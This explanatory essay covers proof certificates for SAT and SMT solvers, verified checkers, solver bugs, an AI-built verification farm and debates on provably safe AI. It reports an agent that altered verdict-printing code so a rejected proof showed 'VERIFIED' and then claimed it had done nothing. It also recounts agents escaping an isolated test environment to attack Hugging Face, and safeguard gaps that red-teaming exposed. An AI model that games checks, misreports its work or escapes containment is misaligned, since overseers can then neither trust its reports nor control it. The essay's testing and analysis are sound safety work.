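3. Clause 4 is ¬x ∨ ¬y, and both parts are false. The checker accepts the empty clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

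If clause 4 were missing, propagation would stop with x and y both true and no contradiction, so the checker would reject the certificate.

This description skips the hard part, which is finding the right clause at each step. A formula can have millions of clauses, and the checker would have to search them after every new value. A certificate in the LRAT format removes the search by listing the clauses to use. In these files, x is 1, y is 2, a minus sign means "not", and 0 ends a list:

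`5 1 0 1 2 0`

`6 0 5 3 4 0`

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only x, with the hint to use clauses 1 and 2 in that order. The second adds clause 6, the empty clause, with the hint to use clauses 5, 3 and 4. The checker looks up only the clauses listed in the hints. If a hint is wrong, the propagation fails and the checker rejects the line, so an untrusted program can supply the hints.

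### DRAT and LRAT

The earliest certificates listed every small logical step, according to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026). RUP certificates were easier for solvers to produce, because a solver only had to print the clauses it learned. In DRAT, the format that became standard, the certificate for the four clauses is just `1 0` and `0`.

DRAT also lets a solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which keeps the checker's list short. Deleting a clause is safe because it can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one.

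The RAT ("resolution asymmetric tautology") rule lets a proof add clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Mathematicians do something similar when they write "without loss of generality". In a problem about colouring numbers, for instance, they may assume that 1 is red, because swapping the names of two colours turns any solution into another solution.

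*Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, by Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, introduced LRAT, which adds hints to DRAT. At first, a separate program, drat-trim, had to search for the hints after the solver finished. Newer solvers such as CaDiCaL write LRAT directly, because a solver can record which clauses it uses as it runs. In the talk *Efficient Certificate Checking*, Pollitt compared the two methods on a formula from a large sudoku. In both, a trimming program prepared the certificate for the checker cake_lpr.

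| | DRAT, with hints added later | LRAT from the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the solver's certificate | 21 GB | 70 GB |
| Solving | 4,801 seconds | 5,100 seconds |
| Trimming, and adding hints to DRAT | 5,639 seconds | 263 seconds |
| Checking | 812 seconds | 900 seconds |
| Total | 11,252 seconds | 6,263 seconds |

The solver took 4,770 seconds without a certificate, so even writing 70 GB of LRAT slowed it by only 7%.

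The SAT competitions, which run solvers on the same formulas, have used DRAT checkers since 2014. In 2020 the organisers used cake_lpr, a formally verified checker, for the "unsatisfiable" answers.

### Two proofs nobody could read

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether all the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains such a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this is impossible. A split exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a certificate of almost 200 terabytes.

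Schur number five needed an even larger certificate. The problem is to colour the numbers from 1 to n so that no solution of a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour. With two colours, n can be at most 4:

1. Colour 1 red. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must be blue.
2. Since 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must be red.
3. Since 1 + 3 = 4, the number 3 must be blue.
4. The number 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

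This argument is unit propagation stated in ordinary language. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proved that the largest n with five colours is 160. The formula for n = 161 has one variable for each pairing of a number with a colour, 805 in all. Some clauses require every number to have a colour, and the others forbid a, b and c from all having the same colour when a + b = c.

Heule split the problem into 10,330,615 cases and had solvers refute them in parallel. The complete proof has three parts. One justifies the assumptions about swapping colours, which takes almost a million added clauses, another refutes every case, and the last shows that the cases cover the whole problem. The part that refutes the cases takes up 2.18 petabytes in compressed LRAT and would take a person about four million years to read at 1,000 characters a minute without a break.

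Solving took 14 years of processor time, adding the hints took 20.5 years, and checking them took 15.6 years. A verified checker had also confirmed the Pythagorean result by then. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that the checker needed 2,608 days of processor time for a problem that took 508 days to solve.

Certificates of this size are hard to keep. Heule and colleagues put a 68-gigabyte file online for rebuilding the Pythagorean certificate, but Szeider (2026) reports in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* that the download link was dead in August 2026. One solution is to send each line straight from the solver to the checker and store nothing, though anyone who doubts the result then has to repeat the whole computation.

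### What do the proofs of the checkers cover?

An LRAT checker is much simpler than a solver, but it can still have bugs. Philipp found that drat-trim and two other unverified checkers accept certificates of unsatisfiability for some satisfiable formulas. Several groups have therefore proved their checkers correct, though the proofs cover different things.

| Checker | Verified in | What the proof covers | What it covers about reading the formula |
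|---|---|---|---|
| ACL2 checker, used for Schur five | ACL2 | The program in ACL2's own language | Heule compared the parsed formula with the original file |
| cake_lpr | HOL4 | Machine code | The parser correctly reads whatever a matching printer writes |
| lrat_isa | Isabelle | Code in LLVM's intermediate representation | The parser follows a formal grammar |
| Philipp's fast checker | Verus, a verifier for Rust | Rust code | The parser follows a formal grammar |

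In *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023) prove that if cake_lpr prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the input file exists and cake_lpr's parser turns it into an unsatisfiable formula. As with Candle, CakeML's verified compiler extends the theorem to the machine code, and users have to trust much the same things.

The parser matters because a checker that misreads the file will refute the wrong formula. Tan and colleagues prove that printing a formula and parsing the result gives the same formula back. Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* calls this only a sanity check. For example, the printer never writes a leading zero, so a parser could pass the check and still read 010 as 8, as drat-trim does.

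Lammich wrote a formal grammar for formula files instead, and proved that his checker, lrat_isa, accepts a file only if the grammar maps it to an unsatisfiable formula. The grammar doesn't allow numbers with leading zeros, so lrat_isa can't accept a file that contains them. But his proof covers the checker only down to LLVM's intermediate representation, so users have to trust the part of LLVM that generates machine code. The checker also leaves out the RAT rule, which the best solvers rarely need.

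A checker must also report its verdict correctly. Philipp's AI agents wrote a checker with a verified main algorithm, but swapping two calls at the end made it print "verified" for every certificate it rejected, and the altered program still passed verification. Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice between those two calls, but the few lines that print the message are still unverified.

### Speed

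Verified checkers used to be much slower than unverified ones. Lammich tested the verified checker lrat_isa on 151 formulas from the 2022 SAT competition. The highly optimised but unverified checker lrat-trim took 16% longer overall than lrat_isa. cake_lpr took about 17 times as long as lrat_isa on the 138 certificates that cake_lpr could check. When CaDiCaL sent its certificate directly to lrat_isa, the two programs together finished only 10% later than CaDiCaL did alone.

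In November 2026 Philipp reported that his checker is as fast as lrat-trim on one processor thread and takes 38% as long on eight. Different threads can check different lines of a RUP certificate because each check uses only the text of earlier clauses, and the order of the checks doesn't matter as long as they all succeed. On smaller certificates the checker was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr. These are rough figures from a laptop that was running other work, but with Lammich's results they show that speed is no longer a good reason to use an unverified checker for ordinary certificates.

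### Does the formula encode the problem?

Even a perfect checker only confirms that the formula it is given is unsatisfiable. A dozen lines of C produced the formula for Schur number five, and Heule chose not to verify them. If those lines had forbidden a + b = c + 1 by mistake, the case a = b = c = 1 would have ruled out every colour for the number 1. The formula would then have been unsatisfiable and had a valid one-line certificate, but that certificate would have proved nothing about Schur's problem.

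Heule would have noticed that mistake, because the same code produced a formula for n = 160 that has solutions. A smaller mistake that still allowed some colourings of 160 numbers could have gone unnoticed.

One safeguard is to write the encoder twice. In *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026), a second program rebuilds the clauses from their definitions and compares them with the originals. Neither program has been proved correct, and both could be based on the same misunderstanding.

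A stronger method is to write the encoder in a proof assistant and prove that if the formula it produces is unsatisfiable, the mathematical claim is true. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) is too pessimistic when it says an encoding's correctness cannot be formally guaranteed, because it can be when the claim itself is a formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement means what they intended.

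### SAT certificates in Lean

Lean users can get such a proof automatically for claims about fixed-size integers, with a tactic called `bv_decide`. Take the claim that if the two highest bits of a byte are 0, then the second-highest bit is 0:

1. The tactic negates the claim and translates it into clauses about single bits. Lean has a proof that this translation is correct. Here the clauses amount to ¬a, ¬b and b, where a and b are the two highest bits.
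2. It runs CaDiCaL, which answers "unsatisfiable" and writes an LRAT certificate. One line is enough: `4 0 2 3 0`.
3. A checker written and verified in Lean checks the certificate by native evaluation.

`bv_decide` treats anything it can't translate into bits as an unknown value. If d = a + b and g is a function it can't translate, it doesn't infer that g(d) = g(a + b), and it may report a false counterexample. Since September 2026 it can take such equalities from `grind`, another Lean tactic, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0.

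Native evaluation requires trusting Lean's compiler. Users who don't want to do that can use a Mathlib command to have the kernel replay the certificate, but the command ran out of memory on a 63-megabyte certificate in Szeider's tests. Szeider's own tool, lrat-catcher, uses the same verified checker as `bv_decide` and reads certificates while the solver writes them. It turns the result into a Lean theorem, using about 15 times as much processor time as lrat_isa.

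Szeider used the tool, with an encoder proved correct in Lean, to prove that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 312 red or blue gives three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. The certificates came to 25.9 terabytes, and Szeider kept none of them. The theorem depends on 914,425 axioms from native evaluation, one for each run. Szeider argues that the number doesn't matter, because all the axioms rely on the same compiler and runtime.

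Szeider's Lean theorem also confirms a correction to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The encyclopedia lists 43 essentially different ways to attack every square of a 16 × 16 chessboard with as few queens as possible, but Rostami and Bright found 371 with a SAT solver in 2025.

Szeider's largest experiment concerned the claim that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. All 174 terabytes of certificates passed the check, but the experiment did not produce a theorem. An early version of lrat-catcher had used the same name for every stream of certificate data, so the resulting axioms described one stream as if it contained many different certificates. Those axioms contradict each other, and fixing them would require solving the whole problem again.

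## Why are SMT solvers harder to trust?

Besides its SAT solver and theories, an SMT solver has to handle quantifiers ("for every j"), and it usually rewrites the formula before searching. All this takes a lot of code. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts 519,367 lines in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, the main SMT solvers for program verification.

Dafny, Verus and F\* (a programming language with its own verifier) turn each claim about a program into a query for an SMT solver. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", they accept the claim. According to Shah and colleagues, program verifiers don't check the solver's proofs.

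Their example is a Verus function that goes through a list `a` and raises a number `ub` whenever it meets a larger element. Before step i, `ub` should be at least as large as every element the loop has already seen. To show that one more step keeps this true, Verus asks the solver for a counterexample, which would have to satisfy three conditions:

- a[j] ≤ ub for every j with 0 ≤ j < i.
- new_ub is the larger of ub and a[i].
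- a[j] > new_ub for some j with 0 ≤ j < i + 1.

The solver shows that this is impossible:

1. It gives the supposed index in the third condition a name, k.
2. The SAT solver splits the problem into two cases, k < i and k ≥ i.
3. If k < i, the first condition applies to k, so a[k] ≤ ub ≤ new_ub. This contradicts the third condition.
4. If k ≥ i, then k = i, because k is a whole number below i + 1. So a[k] = a[i] ≤ new_ub, which is again a contradiction.

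Step 3 requires the solver to pick the useful value of j from infinitely many, and step 4 requires integer arithmetic. The real query has about 6,000 lines because Verus adds axioms about lists and other standard types.

Verus's translation into queries matters as much as the solver. If Verus generated j < i instead of j < i + 1 in the third condition, the query would be unsatisfiable even for a loop that never changed `ub`. Verus would then accept the faulty loop even though the solver had answered the query correctly.

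### Testing solvers with known answers

Fuzzing a solver for wrong answers requires some way to know the right ones. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, build new formulas from old ones in a way that preserves the answer. Take two satisfiable formulas:

- x > 0 and x > 1
- y < 0 and y < 1

Now introduce a variable z that stands for x + y. Then x equals z − y, and y equals z − x. Replacing one x and one y gives a single, less obvious formula:

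x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

The fused formula must be satisfiable, because x = 2 and y = −1 satisfy the original formulas, and adding z = 1 satisfies the fused one. A solver that returns "unsatisfiable" has a bug. To fuse two unsatisfiable formulas, the method joins them with "or" and requires z = x + y, because otherwise a freely chosen z could make the result satisfiable.

The same three researchers also tried a simpler method in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020). It replaces an operator with another that takes the same types, then looks for disagreements between solvers. One starting formula was 2a/a > a · a > 1. Two replacements turned it into this:

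2a/a = a/a = 1

Z3 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" for this formula. The standard for SMT solvers lets division by zero have any value, so a = 0 is a solution if 0/0 is taken to be 1. The formula looks unsatisfiable, because 2a/a is normally 2.

Fuzzers have since begun to use language models. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4 read each theory's documentation and write programs that generate formulas. The fuzzer inserts the generated formulas into the structure of formulas that had triggered bugs before. Earlier fuzzers had used models to generate complete formulas, about half of which were invalid.

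| Method | Bugs reported | Confirmed | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic fusion, 2019 | 57 | 45 | 29 |
| Operator mutation, 2019–2020 | 1,092 | 819 | 184 |
| Once4All, 2025 | 45 | 43 | 4 |

*Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) gives totals for five years of testing, including tests using the first two methods. By July 2024, this testing had led to 1,825 bug reports, including 395 for wrong answers from Z3 and 88 for wrong answers from cvc5 and its predecessor, CVC4.

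These papers count every wrong answer as a soundness bug, but only a wrong "unsatisfiable" can make a verifier accept a faulty program. A wrong "satisfiable" makes it reject a correct one. Many of the bugs also appear only with unusual settings. The bug totals therefore overstate the danger to users of Dafny or Verus, though it is unclear by how much.

Winterer's later tests suggest that newer versions of both solvers are more correct. The four wrong answers Once4All found are consistent with this, but it used a different method, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Most of the bugs it found affected only development versions, so developers were still introducing new ones. Three bugs in Z3 were more than six years old.

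Fuzzing can't show that a solver is free of bugs. In 24-hour tests, none of the fuzzers that Sun and colleagues compared ran even half the lines of either solver, partly because the default settings leave many features off. Comparing solvers' answers also misses a bug when the solvers make the same mistake. Z3 and CVC4 both answered "satisfiable" to one unsatisfiable fused formula, and the researchers who built the formula noticed the error only because they had designed it to be unsatisfiable.

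### Six misplaced lines in cvc5

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a wrong answer can reach a verifier. TBTL develops NAVe, a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Such programs protect digital money and identity data. NAVe represents these programs as equations over a finite field, where arithmetic is modulo a large prime number.

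Many of these equations split a number into bits. If w₀ and w₁ are bits, 2w₀ + w₁ is at most 3, so 2w₀ + w₁ = 4 has no solution. cvc5 used this reasoning as a shortcut, but applied it before checking that the variables were bits. For ordinary field elements, w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 4 is a solution, yet cvc5 returned "unsatisfiable".

To check a program, NAVe combines the program's equations with a description of what counts as an error, then uses cvc5 to search for a solution. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no error is possible, so a single harmless equation like the one above could make cvc5 rule out every error, including real ones. Picus, another verifier for zero-knowledge programs, uses the same part of cvc5.

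TBTL found the bug while testing NAVe and gives no example of a faulty program that passed because of it. The fix moved six lines of code, and cvc5's developers merged it on 27 February 2026.

### Certificates for theory reasoning

A certificate can confirm a single answer even if the solver has bugs. SMT certificates add theory lemmas to the clause-based certificates of SAT solvers. These lemmas are clauses that are true because of what their symbols mean. For example, "x is not above 0, or x is not below 0" is true for every number x. Once a checker has confirmed the lemmas, it can treat them like any other clauses.

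For linear arithmetic, the evidence for a lemma can be a short list of numbers called Farkas coefficients. Suppose a solver says that 2x + 3y ≤ 12, x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 3 can't all be true, and gives the coefficients 1, 2 and 3. The checker multiplies each inequality by its coefficient:

| Inequality | Written with ≤ | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 3y ≤ 12 | 2x + 3y ≤ 12 | 1 | 2x + 3y ≤ 12 |
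| x ≥ 3 | −x ≤ −3 | 2 | −2x ≤ −6 |
| y ≥ 3 | −y ≤ −3 | 3 | −3y ≤ −9 |

Adding the results cancels x and y and leaves 0 ≤ −3, which is false. The checker only has to multiply and add. If linear inequalities over the real numbers contradict each other, suitable coefficients always exist.

Proofs about integers need an extra rule. The equation 2x = 1 has no integer solution, but coefficients alone can't prove this, because x = 1/2 is a real solution. The certificate also has to include a rounding step, which turns 2x ≥ 1 into x ≥ 1 and 2x ≤ 1 into x ≤ 0. These two inequalities contradict each other.

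Other theories need other kinds of evidence. A lemma about equality might state that a = b, so a statement about a is true exactly when the same statement about b is true. For a quantifier, the certificate gives the value the solver used, such as j = k in the Verus example. The solver must also justify each change it made to the formula before the search. These requirements make SMT certificates harder to produce than SAT certificates, and solvers often leave steps out.

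### Formats with gaps

Alethe is a widely used certificate format. *PICID* (2025) describes an Alethe proof as a list of assumptions and steps that ends with the empty clause. Isabelle can replay these proofs, and Rocq can replay some of them. The program Carcara checks them too, but nobody has formally verified it.

Alethe covers fewer theories than cvc5's own format, CPC, which has more than 662 proof rules. Ethos, written in C++, and Logos, written in Lean, both check CPC proofs. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds CPC proofs as ordinary Lean proofs, which Lean's kernel then checks, so users don't have to trust cvc5 or even Lean-SMT's own code. But in 2025 it supported only about 200 of CPC's rules.

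Mohamed and colleagues tested both Ethos and Lean-SMT on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems:

| | Ethos | Lean-SMT |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs from cvc5 | 21,541 | 21,595 |
| Proofs that passed | 21,196 | 15,271 |
| Passed and had no holes | 18,018 | 14,099 |

A hole is a step that cvc5 doesn't justify. Ethos and Lean-SMT check the rest of a proof that contains a hole, but they would miss a mistake in the hole itself. Only the last row is evidence that the solver's answers were right, and it covers 84% of the proofs for Ethos and 65% for Lean-SMT.

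Producing proofs can also slow a solver down. Shah and colleagues gave Z3 one minute for each of 11,674 Dafny queries. It solved 98.0% without producing proofs and 66.5% when producing them. The difference was tiny on F\* queries. Developers who wait for a verifier many times a day therefore have a reason to leave proofs off.

Shah and colleagues' own solver, Sundance, avoids most of this overhead. It has only 13,612 lines of code and makes few changes to a formula before the search. Its parts exchange only clauses, so a record of those clauses can serve as the proof. With proof production always on, it solved 73.7% of the Dafny queries. However, its proof checker can use other SMT solvers to confirm theory lemmas, and users then have to trust those solvers instead.

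Writing correct certificates is difficult for AI too. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent wrote a competitive solver for a single theory. Getting Lean to accept the solver's proofs was the hardest part, and some still failed.

### Philipp's verification farm

In November 2026 Philipp presented a "verification farm" that aims to make trusting the solver unnecessary. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all of its code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

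For each certificate format, the agents first wrote a specification and a simple checker in Isabelle and proved that the checker accepts only correct answers. They then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. Verus relies on Z3, so the checker for Z3's answers would itself have depended on Z3. To avoid this, the agents extended Z3 to write certificates and ran Verus on the Rust checkers again, counting an answer from Z3 only if both SMT checkers accepted its certificate. The Isabelle checker depends on neither Verus nor Z3.

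A certificate may contain holes, but the check fails if the final contradiction depends on any of them. The checkers also confirm that every assumption used comes from the original query.

The farm certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them. The other 16 involved fixed-size bit-vectors, so a separate program translated them into SAT formulas and checked LRAT certificates for the formulas. The whole process took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus took to verify the packages.

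The perfect score is weak evidence about other people's code, because 3,533 of the queries come from the farm's three Rust checkers and the rest come from small examples that Philipp or the agents had written. The format also doesn't support strings or the theory of arrays.

The agents also addressed part of the translation problem. Verus turns Rust code into queries in several stages, and a validator checks the last stage for each query. During development, the validator reported complete success while accepting a false claim. A reviewing agent found that two programs read a specially written name differently, so one program approved a different query from the one the other program had checked.

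### Defects in other tools

The agents compared their checkers with existing tools and found faults in three proof checkers:

- **lrat-check** accepted a certificate that consisted of the empty clause with no reasons.
- **lrat-trim** let a certificate use "x or not x" as if it forced x to have a particular value.
- **drat-trim**, which reads 010 as 8, saw a contradiction between "x₈" and "not x₁₀" when the file wrote 10 as 010.

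The agents also found faults in five solvers:

- **Z3** was asked for a set B that contains 0, has no elements other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four elements when combined with itself. It answered "unsatisfiable", although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} works.
- **Boolector** and an older version of **Bitwuzla** confused local names. In "let a be 5 and b be a", the standard says that b takes the value a had before this line. Boolector gave b the new value, 5.
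- **clasp**, a solver for rule-based logic programs, reported that a program with two solutions had none. In another case it called a solution optimal when a better one existed.
- **Sundance** ignored commands that withdraw an assumption. After a script had assumed x = 1, withdrawn it and assumed x = 2, Sundance answered "unsatisfiable".

Sundance's mistake matters most for certificates because its proof was valid. The proof correctly showed that x can't be both 1 and 2, but that wasn't the problem in the script. Shah and colleagues had checked the proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer Sundance gave in their tests, and all passed except one that timed out. Such a check can't detect that a solver misread the problem unless the checker reads the original script itself, as Philipp's SMT checkers do.

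None of these faults affected the farm's own results. On 18 November, Philipp reported the ones in drat-trim, lrat-trim, Sundance, Z3 and clasp. Within three days, clasp's developers had fixed both of theirs, and Z3's developers had fixed two of their three.

### Attacks on the farm's safeguards

Philipp then tested whether an agent could get a false result past the farm. The first plan was to let AI agents attack it freely, but their safety training made them refuse or stop, so Philipp used a fixed list of planted faults instead.

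| Planted fault | Attempts | Successful at first |
|---|---|---|
| False SAT certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Query that doesn't match the program | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden assumption | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can't fail | 7 | 7 |
| False message from unverified output code | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers and the validator stopped every attack on them. The weaknesses were in the ordinary programs that enforced the rules. For example, the farm stopped editing tools from changing frozen specifications but did not stop shell commands from doing so. A search for unapproved assumptions missed one in a file with an unusual extension.

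After repairs, none of the planted faults got through. As Philipp says, this shows only that the repairs work against known attacks. One attacking agent had already changed the code that prints the verdict, so that a rejected proof could appear as "VERIFIED". It then reported that it had created nothing.

### What the farm still trusts

Philipp's list of trusted components is shorter than the usual one for Verus, but it isn't short:

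- Isabelle's kernel and code generator, and the compilers.
- The early stages of Verus's translation, and its standard library, including the proofs in it.
- Several programs that read input files, which no person has reviewed.
- The code that prints verdicts.
- The specifications, with about 2,500 lines in Isabelle and as many again in Verus. Reviewers and tests compare the two versions, but there is no proof that they match.
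- The programs that protect the specifications, which run under the same user account as the agents.

Almost all the agents use the same model, so a reviewing agent may miss the same errors as the agent whose work it reviews. A specification can also permit harmful behaviour. The specification for SAT certificates requires only that accepted formulas be unsatisfiable, so a checker that secretly copied its input elsewhere would still satisfy it.

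The early stages of Verus are a known weakness. Philipp lists three bugs in the version the farm uses, each of which lets an ordinary program "prove" a false claim. In these cases Verus produces a query that is unsatisfiable, so the farm would certify it. The farm's own checkers don't use the affected features, but other people's programs might.

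## Can checked proofs stand in for human understanding of AI systems?

Philipp's farm checks programs whose purpose people could write down. Some researchers want to apply the same method to AI systems themselves, so that nobody has to understand how a system works if a small checker accepts a proof that it is safe.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case that checked proofs can stand in for human understanding. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Under their proposal, people would write the safety requirements, and AI would write the program and the proof but not the checker. Chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines would not run anything without a valid proof.

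They expect proofs about ordinary code rather than about large neural networks. A network would learn a task, and other software would turn what it had learned into that code. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, a tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add. Researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. This is an easy case, because everyone agrees on what addition is.

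Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is right in principle for a finite computer, because if the property held, checking every state the computer can reach would prove it. But a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, so the proof may be far too long to find. Failing to find a proof is therefore only weak evidence that the system is unsafe.

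### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three parts that such a guarantee needs. Suppose an AI system has written a controller for the heater of a chemical tank:

- The **world model** describes how actions affect the world. Here, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute when the heater is on, and doesn't rise when it is off.
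- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. The tank must stay below 60 degrees.
- The **verifier** checks a proof that the controller meets the specification in this model. The controller reads the temperature every minute and turns the heater off for the next minute if the reading is 57 or more.

The proof uses the invariant that every reading is below 59 degrees. The tank starts at 20 degrees. If a reading is below 57, the next one is below 59. If it is 57 or more, the heater turns off and the temperature doesn't rise. The tank therefore never reaches 60 degrees, however long the controller runs. People can accept this without knowing how the AI came up with the proof.

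Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which requires a proof that people can read. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

The world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, the real system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. ε can't be derived from the proof, so someone has to estimate it from evidence about the world.

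### From AI control to cybersecurity

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought automated theorem proving was in a "pre-revolution stage", and the proofs of 2026 show they were right. Specifications and world models have advanced much less.

Safeguarded AI was to be the largest test of the approach. Dalrymple led the programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. In June 2025 the programme invited bids to lead its machine-learning work, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). In November ARIA (2025) reported that it had stopped the selection and would instead build a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance, including software and hardware verification.

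ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes tools that let "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified work. Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on these tools and on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, so the change isn't evidence that the original plan was impossible. But ARIA never funded the general-purpose system that could have proved the critics wrong, and its new goals are closer to what CompCert and seL4 had already achieved.

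### Can anyone prove that a world model is accurate?

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, attributes the most substantial critiques to Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, while safety depends on physical events. If a faulty valve let hot water into the tank, the temperature could rise by 5 degrees in a minute. The tank could then overheat even though the proof was still valid.

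Engineers can inspect a valve, but they can't check everything a new DNA sequence might do in a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell for just 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the knowledge needed to guarantee what a sequence would do to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Even with a perfect model, a buyer would have to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check this.

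Among supporters, Martinez Suñe points out that the guarantee can limit the probability of harm rather than rule out all failures, and Ammann adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, "at most 2 degrees a minute" is true whether the real figure is 1.3 or 1.9. This works well for tanks, but wider limits also rule out more harmless actions. Limits wide enough to cover every way a person might react to a sentence could rule out almost everything a chatbot might say.

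Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. I don't find this convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. They reply more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model these are at least written down where people can challenge them.

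In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro proposed an approach that avoids most of the biology. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would have to refuse all others. It is easy to specify and check whether a sequence is on a list. The proof would cover the machine, but people on the board would still have to judge which sequences are harmful.

For many kinds of harm, no one can write such a list. Advice to fast for a day may be fine for one person and dangerous for someone with diabetes, so a specification of "harmful advice" needs to cover the listener as well as the words. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can substitute a simpler measure, but a capable system may find actions that score well on it and still do harm.

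### A proof could not have stopped the July breach

Kang and Kim agree that only a proof can establish safety for every input, because no number of failed attacks can rule out a successful one. They recommend designing systems so that people can prove them safe before using them. But a proof is useful only if its model of the system matches what people actually run.

They illustrate this with a breach in July 2026. OpenAI had put AI agents in an isolated environment to test their hacking skills. Only the package registry, which supplied software, had internet access, and that access was limited. The agents escaped through the registry, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but the tests treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, when the agents could also make it send requests to other servers.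 A proof based on the same assumption about the registry would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

### The argument since 1979

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They wrote that mathematicians trust a theorem after colleagues have read, criticised and reused its proof, and that formal proofs about programs would never earn that trust because they are too long and dull for anyone to read.

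"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) correctly predicted that hardly anyone would read proofs of programs, but it underestimated their value. The verified parts of CompCert and seL4 have had far fewer known bugs than the unverified code around them. Even the recorded changes to seL4 that needed the most proof work took far less than the original verification, although the paper saw no reason why a modified program should be easier to verify than the original.

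The social process they described still exists, but people now apply it to definitions and checkers. For Yang–Mills theory, for example, a committee spent weeks deciding how to state the theorem.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can apply to a program as an abstract object but not to the physical machine that runs it, which people can only observe and test. Experience with seL4 supports him, since one development board behaved in ways that its formal model ruled out. This limits what proofs cover, but they are still worth using, because engineers can thoroughly test one formal model of a processor and use it in proofs about many programs.

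*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies the 1979 argument to OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers. It is persuasive about definitions. By Euler's formula, a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces has V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians needed about a century to settle on a definition that excludes such cases.

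The 1979 paper is less persuasive when it predicts that formal provers will "always report *FAILED*" on truly interesting theorems, since Lean had accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by late November. Omohundro says the paper set computer science back by decades, which would be hard to show.

### Verified but not understood

DeMillo and Lipton's other complaint is that an unreadable proof conveys only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". Readers can't learn a technique from it to use on other problems. A commenter on the Computational Complexity blog contrasts this with Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which introduced methods that other mathematicians have since used elsewhere.

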